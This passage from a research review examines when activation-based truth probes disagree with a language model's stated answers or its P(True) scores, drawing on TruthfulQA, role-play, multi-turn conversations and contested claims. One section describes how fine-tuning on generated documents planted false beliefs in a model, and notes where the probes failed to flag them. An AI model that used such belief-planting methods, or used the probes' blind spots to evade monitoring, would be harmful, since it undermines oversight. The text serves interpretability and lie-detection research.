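We can usually infer little about individual disagreements from average scores, but the gap here is large enough to set some limits. AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer that a signal orders correctly, so the accuracy identity for yes/no questions applies to these pairs too. If P(True) and the probe scored the same answers, they must order at least 45% of the pairs differently on TruthfulQA, compared with at most 16% on the other datasets. The probe is right on at least 88% of the TruthfulQA pairs they order differently.

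Most of these pairs combine answers to different questions, so the limits don't show which questions the signals disagree on. They also give no information about the answers the model would write on its own. When Qwen2-7B answered TruthfulQA questions in its own words, a simple keyword match marked 56% of its answers wrong. The published averages don't show whether the probe contradicted P(True) mainly on those questions, which would make disagreement a good error flag, or equally often on the other 44%, which would make it useless for finding the model's errors.

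A probe may also do worse on a model's own answers than on supplied ones. On CommonsenseQA, where the model can answer with an easily marked letter, Cho and colleagues' detector scored 0.957 on supplied answers and 0.688 on Qwen2-7B's own answers. A supplied wrong answer may be one the model would never give, whereas its own wrong answers are the ones to which it assigned the highest probability. Cho and colleagues tried the same test with free-form answers on TruthfulQA, but their two automatic markers agreed too rarely to give a usable score.

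### What a myth sounds like

The supervised probe was trained on TruthfulQA's labels, while P(True) was not. The wrong answers in this dataset are popular beliefs, and many of the right answers correct them. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the usual phrasing of myths and corrections, even if the activations did not separately encode which claims are true.

Cho and colleagues ran two main controls for wording. A probe given only the length of the answer scored 0.54, so length explains almost nothing. They also put phrases such as "To be precise," in front of each answer. A probe trained on the original answers still scored 0.926 on prefixed answers to questions it had not seen. But a prefix leaves the rest of the answer unchanged, including any negation or hedging, so this control does not rule out that the probe relies on those cues.

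Negation words predict whether a TruthfulQA answer is true better than length does. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) describes each answer by six surface features, including negation words, hedging, word count and variety of vocabulary. A logistic regression on these features alone, without the question, reached 68.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715. Removing word count lowered the AUROC only to 0.709, but removing the negation features lowered it to 0.592. The paper's project page reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. If true and false answers are equally common, an answer that opens with a negation is therefore true about 80% of the time.

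The six features reach an AUROC of 0.715, so they can't account for a probe that reaches 0.94. But activations hold much more information about wording than those features do, so Namjoo and colleagues tested pairs in which the wording cues favor the false answer. They had a language model write 131 new pairs of answers about misconceptions. The false answers opened with negations, hedged and ran longer, while the true ones were plain positive statements. A second set of 131 pairs covered ordinary facts, with no instructions about style. The table shows how often classifiers on frozen activations picked the true answer. Guessing would give 50%.

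| Model | Reversed cues, trained on all of TruthfulQA | Reversed cues, trained on a cleaned subset | Ordinary facts, trained on all of TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 45.0% | 63.4% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 47.3% | 51.9% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 57.3% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58.8% | 63.4% | 66.4% |

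The cleaned subset has 476 of the 790 pairs and leaves out those that most reinforce the surface cues. Training on it helped five of these six classifiers with the reversed pairs, which shows that they had been relying partly on wording. Cho and colleagues' probe on Llama-3.2-3B had their highest TruthfulQA score, 0.97, but Namjoo and colleagues' classifier for the same model preferred the false answer in nearly three-quarters of the reversed pairs. Five of the nine classifiers that Namjoo and colleagues tried fell below 50%, but with only 131 pairs, just two were clearly below it.

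Their classifiers differ from Cho and colleagues' probes, which read the best layer of each model, and probes on a better layer might be less affected by the reversed cues. But reliance on wording would also help to explain why Cho and colleagues' TruthfulQA probes transferred so poorly to other datasets, and may even explain why they ranked HaluEval's answers backwards. HaluEval's false answers average 11.2 words and its correct ones 2.3, and the six surface features alone reach an AUROC of 0.973 there. A probe that associates fuller, more hedged answers with truth would tend to rank HaluEval's false answers above its correct ones. Length alone barely predicts truth on TruthfulQA, so other features of the wording would have to contribute.

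Two results suggest a more substantial signal. Adding the probe's direction to Qwen2-7B's activations as it generated answers lowered its error rate on TruthfulQA to 52%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 61%. Random directions had almost no effect. However, the scoring compared each answer's wording with that of the reference answers, so pushing the model towards "No" and cautious phrasing could improve its score without making its answers more accurate.

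Methods without human truth labels can also do well on TruthfulQA. CCS did so on the two larger models, as did Wen and colleagues' search for mutually predictable labels. But consistent wording can help these methods too. If one answer in most pairs opens with "No", CCS can separate the answers by that word, and the labels become easier to predict from one another.

The comparison is therefore good evidence that output signals rank TruthfulQA answers badly and that activations contain information that can rank them better. It is weaker evidence that this information represents truth. Repeating Cho and colleagues' comparison on the cleaned subset would show how much of the probe's lead remains.

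### Falsehoods added by training

TruthfulQA doesn't measure which myths a particular model has adopted. Researchers can control which falsehood a model adopts by training the model on it, and then check whether a truth probe still classifies it as untrue.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims and Llama-3.3-70B. For each claim, they generated about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, set in a world where the claim is true. They then fine-tuned the model on these documents mixed with ordinary web text. The claims ranged from plausible to absurd:

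- Events after the model's original training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025.
- Earlier events that could have happened but did not, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV Golf league.
- Subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane.
- Blatant errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

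A probe was trained on the edited model using 200 general-knowledge questions unrelated to the claims. For most claims, the probe classified the false claim as true and the fact it replaced as false. If the model answers that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, such a probe classifies that answer as true, so there is no disagreement to detect.

The exceptions were mostly blatant errors, which the probe was more likely to keep classifying as false. The model's answers about these errors also conflicted. After training on the inverse cube law, for example, it used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Disagreement was therefore most likely to persist on the claims that people would most easily recognise as false without a probe.

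Slocum and colleagues also tested persuasive system prompts, writing 20 for each claim and using the one that worked best. The probe mostly classified these claims as true too, although the model often abandoned them when challenged. A probe classifying an answer as true therefore doesn't show that the model will keep giving it. But the model usually maintained claims it had learned from documents when challenged, and prompting Qwen3-32B to reason more before answering did not consistently weaken them either.

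Probes designed to find the implanted falsehoods did better. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and also used 20 facts that they did not implant. They trained each probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. Because some of the implanted facts were true, a probe could not succeed merely by recognising what the fine-tuning had added. The probes identified most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

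A probe could still use the model's activations to distinguish many adopted falsehoods from facts, even where an ordinary truth probe classified the falsehoods as true. However, it may have been detecting something other than truth. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe responded partly to how normal a statement seemed. Training such a probe also requires labelled examples of falsehoods the model has adopted, which are hard to obtain outside an experiment.

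A truth probe may be more likely to reject an ordinary myth than an implanted one, because ordinary training text contains corrections alongside the myths. In these experiments, nearly all the new text about a claim supported it. Neither study tests this difference directly.

### Playing a character from the past

A model can also state a falsehood because it is playing someone who believed it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, using 10 historical figures and five typical characters from past eras. For each, they wrote 120 statements that people of the time accepted but that are now known to be false. One statement for Charles Darwin was that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether.

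They trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and scaled the scores so that the average false statement got 0 and the average true one got 1. They also placed a claim in the conversation as if the model had made it, then replied that many experts disagree. A model that stood by the claim was counted as "defending" it. In a separate test, they checked whether the model used the claim when reasoning about a related question.

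| Training of Llama-3.3-70B | Rise in probe score for false claims | Defended | Used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In the first row, the models adopted the character's identity in 98% of tests, but the probe still gave the character's false beliefs an average score of only 0.43, compared with 0.86 for statements that were true both then and now. Prompts that described the character, or gave examples of its answers, also changed the probe's scores little. A probe would therefore still tend to score the character's false claims as false. But 0.43 is not far below the halfway point, so it would probably score a fair number of them as true.

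Longer character training used a written description of the character's views, then had the model practise describing itself in that role. The probe's output shifted in the same direction as the model's answers, but only part of the way, and the model defended the false claims more than four times as often. Its behaviour changed much more than the probe's output, so disagreement is possible even on claims the model holds to firmly.

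Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on narrow harmful material, here bad medical advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. The rise of 0.28 is for claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible, so the last row covers different statements from the first two. The probe's score moved with the model's answer more here than in the other rows, but only about a quarter of the distance from false to true.

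Individual probe scores also partly indicated how firmly the model held a claim. In the models trained on 300 answers, the defence rate rose from about 7% for statements scoring one standard deviation below average to 27% for those one standard deviation above. The correlation was weak (0.21), but it suggests that the model may retract a claim it has just made if the claim scores low.

### Conversations that turn the probe round

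Role-play sometimes changes a probe's output. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on questions about subjects it had apparently just been discussing. In one conversation, written in advance and replayed to the model, the assistant described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god.

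A probe trained on ordinary questions reversed its classifications when the prompt said it was "opposite day" and gave examples of false answers. To make the probe more robust, the researchers added opposite-day versions of the questions to its training data before testing it on the chakra conversation. After that conversation, the model's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. The new probe still classified general science questions correctly, but on questions about chakras it reversed along with the model's answers, so it did not flag them as wrong.

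CCS did worse. It usually fell below chance on questions about the subject of a long conversation, and it was sometimes unreliable on general questions too. Science fiction stories had much less effect than conversations in which the assistant appeared to have made the claims. When the model argued two sides in turn, the probe's classifications changed depending on which side the model was playing.

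These results seem to conflict with those of Sturgeon and colleagues, possibly because the prompts differed. In the chakra conversation, the assistant argued for false claims about the subject of the test, while the historical prompts mostly described who the character was and how it spoke. A probe's output might stay the same when a model adopts an identity but change when the context contains arguments for a specific claim. The results from persuasive prompts in the implanted-fact experiments also fit this explanation, but no study has compared the two kinds of prompt on the same model with the same probe. Lampinen and colleagues also used only a few conversations, and their smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, showed little change.

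### When a user questions an answer

Disagreement between signals can also change after a single user message. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked models short factual questions, then sent a follow-up that either asked for the answer again, agreed with it, proposed a wrong answer or supplied the right one. Tran fitted a supervised probe to the first answers and applied it unchanged to the second.

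Qwen2.5-7B got 81 of 200 TriviaQA questions wrong at first, and asking again corrected none of them. The probe's score for these repeated errors rose by 0.32 on average, even when Tran tested the probe only on questions it had not been trained on. P(True) barely changed. Repetition alone could therefore make an error that the probe had scored as doubtful look correct.

Tran concludes that this probe follows the answer the model keeps rather than the truth. The main evidence is that the probe's score rose when the model repeated an error. The score also rose when the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one and fell when a user talked it out of a right answer, but a probe that tracked truth would do the same. The conclusion also depends on the model, because on repeated errors the score rose less in Llama-3-8B and fell in Mistral-7B and Phi-4. In Qwen2.5-14B, it rose or fell depending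 on whether the user asked again or agreed.

After a user had proposed a wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B's probe was worse than P(True) at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.848 to 0.649, while P(True)'s went from 0.852 to 0.862. By the same calculation as for TruthfulQA, P(True) correctly ordered at least 72% of the pairs on which the two signals disagreed. On TruthfulQA, the probe was the more reliable of the two when they disagreed. Refitting the original probe to second-turn answers might narrow the gap.

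## Contested claims and statements that are neither true nor false

"The voting age should be 16" has no answer that everyone accepts, yet a truth probe scores it like any other sentence. The formula σ(w·h + b) gives a number for every activation, and a cut-off of 0.5 turns that number into "true" or "false". A model can reply that the question is a matter of opinion but a two-way probe cannot, so some disagreements between the two come from the format alone.

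Probes could still be useful for contested claims if their scores stayed near 0.5, or if several probes that agree on plain facts disagreed on these claims. Ordinary training doesn't encourage either outcome. Supervised probes are usually trained only on statements labelled true or false, so their scores for anything else are extrapolations. An unusual sentence whose activation lies far from the cut-off will get a score near 0 or 1, regardless of why the activation lies there.

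CCS has another problem if its training data include contested claims. Its confidence term penalises scores near 0.5, so training favours any feature that clearly separates these claims into two groups. For political claims, an obvious candidate is whether the claim leans left or right.

A score of 0.5 is also hard to interpret. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) lists four possible reasons for such a score: the model lacks the relevant knowledge, the probe had too little training, the sentence makes no claim (such as a request to pass the salt), or the claim is unfinished, as in "Boston is in".

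### Value claims mixed with arithmetic

Canavan and colleagues mixed value claims with arithmetic to see whether a method's confidence would differ between them. The arithmetic items were right and wrong solutions to GSM8K problems. The value claims were political statements typical of liberals or conservatives, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. GPT-4o mini rewrote the political statements so that each answered a question and contained only claims that nobody could mark as objectively correct or incorrect. They tested Llama 3.1 70B.

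Ideally, correct solutions would get very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and political claims scores in between. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues defined

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / Var(X)

Var(X) = ½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²

where G is the set of scores for arithmetic, P is the set for political claims, μ_G and μ_P are their averages, and X is an equal mixture of the two sets. The measure is the share of the mixture's variance that comes from differences among the arithmetic scores. The invented cases below show how it behaves.

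| Standard deviation, arithmetic | Standard deviation, political | Gap between averages | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 31% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 67% |

No method without labels for the task reached 60%, although some ranked the arithmetic solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. If the two averages were equal, a value below 60% would mean the political scores were at least 82% as spread out as the arithmetic ones. Canavan and colleagues conclude that the methods were about as confident on value claims as on arithmetic.

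That conclusion is weaker for some methods, because the measure also falls when the averages move apart, as in the fourth row. This happened with CCS, which largely separated arithmetic from politics. A prompting method in which the model repeatedly relabels its own examples is a clearer case of overconfidence, because it ranked the arithmetic well and still gave political claims firm scores.

The measure can also make a probe look better than it is. In the last row, suppose the arithmetic scores are split evenly between −1 and +1 and every political claim scores +1. The probe then treats every political claim exactly like a correct solution, yet its relative confidence is 67%, better than any tested method achieved.

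A supervised probe did produce the intended pattern when its training included political claims with a target of 0.5. But arithmetic and political claims look so different that the probe could have learned to give 0.5 to anything political without representing whether a claim has an answer. Political claims that have answers, such as those about last year's unemployment rate, would be a harder test.

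### When a factual question gets a political answer

The LIAR experiment by Canavan and colleagues tested the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on political statements of this kind, taken from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Every method except ensembles of PCA probes matched political leaning better than factual correctness, even when the prompt asked about the facts. This includes prompting methods, which don't use activations but rely on the output margin, the difference between the model's output scores for two answer words. A probe and the output margin can therefore agree about a political statement because both reflect its leaning.

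Suppose a probe tracks political leaning perfectly, half the statements are left-wing, and the model's stated answers are right on 70% of them, with errors unrelated to leaning. The probe and the answer would disagree on half of the statements. The answer would be wrong on 30% of those and on 30% of the rest, so disagreement would not help locate the errors. Two probes that both tracked leaning would agree on every statement but be right on only half of them.

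### Adding "neither" as a third class

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained the probe to classify statements as true, false or neither. Their "neither" statements are about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A program generated the names from the letter patterns of real ones, and the researchers removed any that turned out to exist. The true and false statements concern the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words.

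The method fits three linear probes, one for each class against the other two. Most truth probes use only the last token, but these can use any token in the statement. The first round of fitting finds the tokens that best distinguish a class. The second round fits the final probe, and its positive examples are only high-scoring tokens from the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". The method then converts the three scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

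*Conformal prediction* then decides whether those probabilities are clear enough for a verdict. It needs a separate calibration set of labelled statements. For each possible label y, the method computes

s(y) = ½[1 − (p_y − largest other probability)]

which is low when y is well ahead of the alternatives. The threshold is the value that s stays below for the correct labels of 90% of the calibration statements. For a new statement, the method keeps every label whose s is within the threshold. It gives a verdict if exactly one label remains and abstains otherwise.

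Suppose the threshold is 0.4. A statement with probabilities of 0.70 for true, 0.20 for false and 0.10 for neither has s values of 0.25, 0.75 and 0.80, so the verdict is "true". If the probabilities are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, no label has an s value below 0.4, so the probe abstains.

The 90% figure is an average, and it holds only if new statements resemble the calibration set. On word definitions, the probe for Llama-3-8B almost never abstained, and it was right on 97% of invented statements but only 87% of true statements and 85% of false ones. The calibration set covered cities, medicines and words, so the guarantee does not extend to opinions.

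The two-class probe used for comparison was a difference-of-means probe that read the last token. It also used conformal prediction, and a score outside the confident ranges for both true and false counted as "neither". A third probe had all three classes but was trained only on last tokens. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B as Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The scores for the three-class probes are reduced in proportion to how often they abstain.

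| Dataset | Two classes | Three classes, last token | Three classes, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Medical uses | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Word definitions | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

On cities and words, most of the improvement came with the third class, partly because the two-class probe was not trained on any invented names. Across 16 models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, the full method scored 0.86 to 0.90 on cities and 0.52 to 0.80 on medicines. The two-class probe scored 0.53 to 0.75 on cities and 0.30 to 0.45 on medicines.

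The "neither" probe may only be detecting unfamiliar words. It often worked well in early layers, before the true and false probes did, and it sometimes responded to "Staakess" before the sentence had made any claim. In Llama-3-8B, statements about moniliasis, a real infection, fell close to the "neither" region. A probe that detects unfamiliar words could easily miss an opinion about taxes, which contains none, but the datasets include no opinions to test this.

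### Where the probe and the answer part ways

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also prompted each model to choose among numbered options, including ones that counted as "neither". The published results therefore allow a comparison between probe and answer on statements with no truth value. These are the verdicts for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on invented names:

| Dataset | Two-class probe: true / false / neither | Stated answer: true / false / neither | Three-class probe: neither |
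|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 52% / 11% / 37% | 0% / 28% / 71% | 100% |
| Medical uses | 40% / 49% / 10% | 0% / 46% / 54% | 99% |
| Word definitions | 31% / 62% / 7% | 1% / 37% / 62% | 98% |

The two-class probe classified about half of the invented city statements as true, and the model's answer almost never did, so the two signals disagreed on roughly half or more of these statements. The totals for statements about real things similarly set a maximum for how often the signals disagreed, assuming that both were tested on the same statements.

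| Dataset | Disagreement on real names | Disagreement on invented names |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | At most 14% | At least 52% |
| Medical uses | At most 46% | At least 44% |
| Word definitions | At most 45% | At least 55% |

Disagreement was more common on invented names for cities and words, but the medical figures are inconclusive. Most of this disagreement would be a poor sign of a wrong answer. On invented cities, the stated answer was right 71% of the time and the probe 37%, so when exactly one of them was right, it was usually the answer. Treating disagreement as a warning would have flagged many cases in which the model had correctly declined to call a statement true or false.

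The label "neither" is also debatable here. If no city called Staakess exists, one could reasonably say that the statement "Staakess is in Marbate" is false. On that view, some of the model's "false" answers were right too, and the probe's "true" verdicts look worse.

### Relabelling what counts as true

Experimenters have to decide how to label such statements when they train a probe, and that choice can change how the probe classifies ordinary facts. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this effect in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*. They used the same three subjects and 16 models, with a version of the all-token probe that separates true statements from everything else.

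The researchers added fictional statements, such as one placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, and random activations with the same average and spread as real ones. They first fitted a probe with all of these labeled "not true", then relabeled one kind as "true" and fitted the probe again. Only the labels changed between fits, whereas a test for probe noise keeps the labels and changes the seed or the sample.

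The table shows how many true test statements changed verdict, pooled over the 16 models. The percentages come from the published counts, and a few differ slightly from those in the paper.

| Kind relabelled as true | City locations | Medical uses | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | 4.9% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| All fictional statements | 1.1% | 1.2% | 9.0% |
| Fictional statements true within their story | 0.9% | 1.3% | 5.8% |
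| Random activations | 2.9% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

Invented names moved the boundary most in every subject. In word definitions, the new probe's direction was often nearly at right angles to the first probe's. The new probe rejected 47% of the true definitions that the first had accepted, although the relabelling was supposed to widen the "true" class.

Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. Gotham City probably appears many times in the models' training data, and activations for fictional statements form a separate group, far from those for real ones. Activations for invented names lie close to those for true and false statements, so a boundary that puts them on the "true" side also has to cut through the real statements.

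The number of relabelled statements probably matters too. The word dataset has 3,500 statements with invented words, 2,448 fictional ones and only 2,469 true ones, so after relabelling, most of the "true" class was statements with invented words. But the number of statements can't explain the whole difference, because the medical dataset has 1,000 invented statements and 804 fictional ones, and the invented ones still caused about ten times as many changes as the fictional ones.

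The order also depends on the probe. When Dies and colleagues repeated the experiment with a difference-of-means probe, fictional statements caused the most changes in all three subjects, and word definitions became the most stable subject instead of the least. They attribute this to the method's reliance on averages, which a distant group of activations can shift substantially. The experiment shows that two teams with the same model and the same facts could get conflicting probes because they classified the unclear statements differently, but it doesn't establish that unfamiliar statements are the most disruptive for truth probes in general.

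### Disagreement when there is no agreed answer

The results for invented names may not carry over to value claims, which are difficult for reasons other than unfamiliar words. Canavan and colleagues report how widely each method's scores were spread on political claims, but not whether two methods classified the same claim the same way. In their LIAR results, nearly all the methods tracked political leaning, although their training differed widely. This suggests that the methods are more likely to agree because they track leaning than to disagree in a way that reflects real uncertainty.

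Political leaning could also make two probes disagree on every claim. The CCS loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", and value claims have no correct labels to settle it. Two probes that detect leaning equally well could therefore have opposite signs, with one classifying left-wing claims as true and the other classifying right-wing claims as true. Neither complete agreement nor complete disagreement would show that the probes had detected that the claims were contested. Sorting the verdicts by the claims' political leaning would reveal both patterns.

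Such a study can't score the disagreements as hits or misses. "Error" has no clear meaning where there is no agreed answer, so accuracy is undefined for both the stated answer and the probe. Using majority opinion as the label would make the calculation possible, but the flag would then detect departures from the majority.

In any test set that mixes facts with opinions, the way opinions are counted changes how accurate the disagreement flag appears. Suppose disagreement flags 150 questions, 90 factual and 60 matters of opinion, and the model's answer is wrong on 54 of the factual ones. The flag is right on 60% of the factual questions. Counting the opinions as false alarms would lower that figure to 36%, and counting them as hits would raise it to 76%, with no change in the model or the probe. Opinions therefore need a separate count, which can record how often the signals disagree and how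 confident each one is, but not which of them is right.
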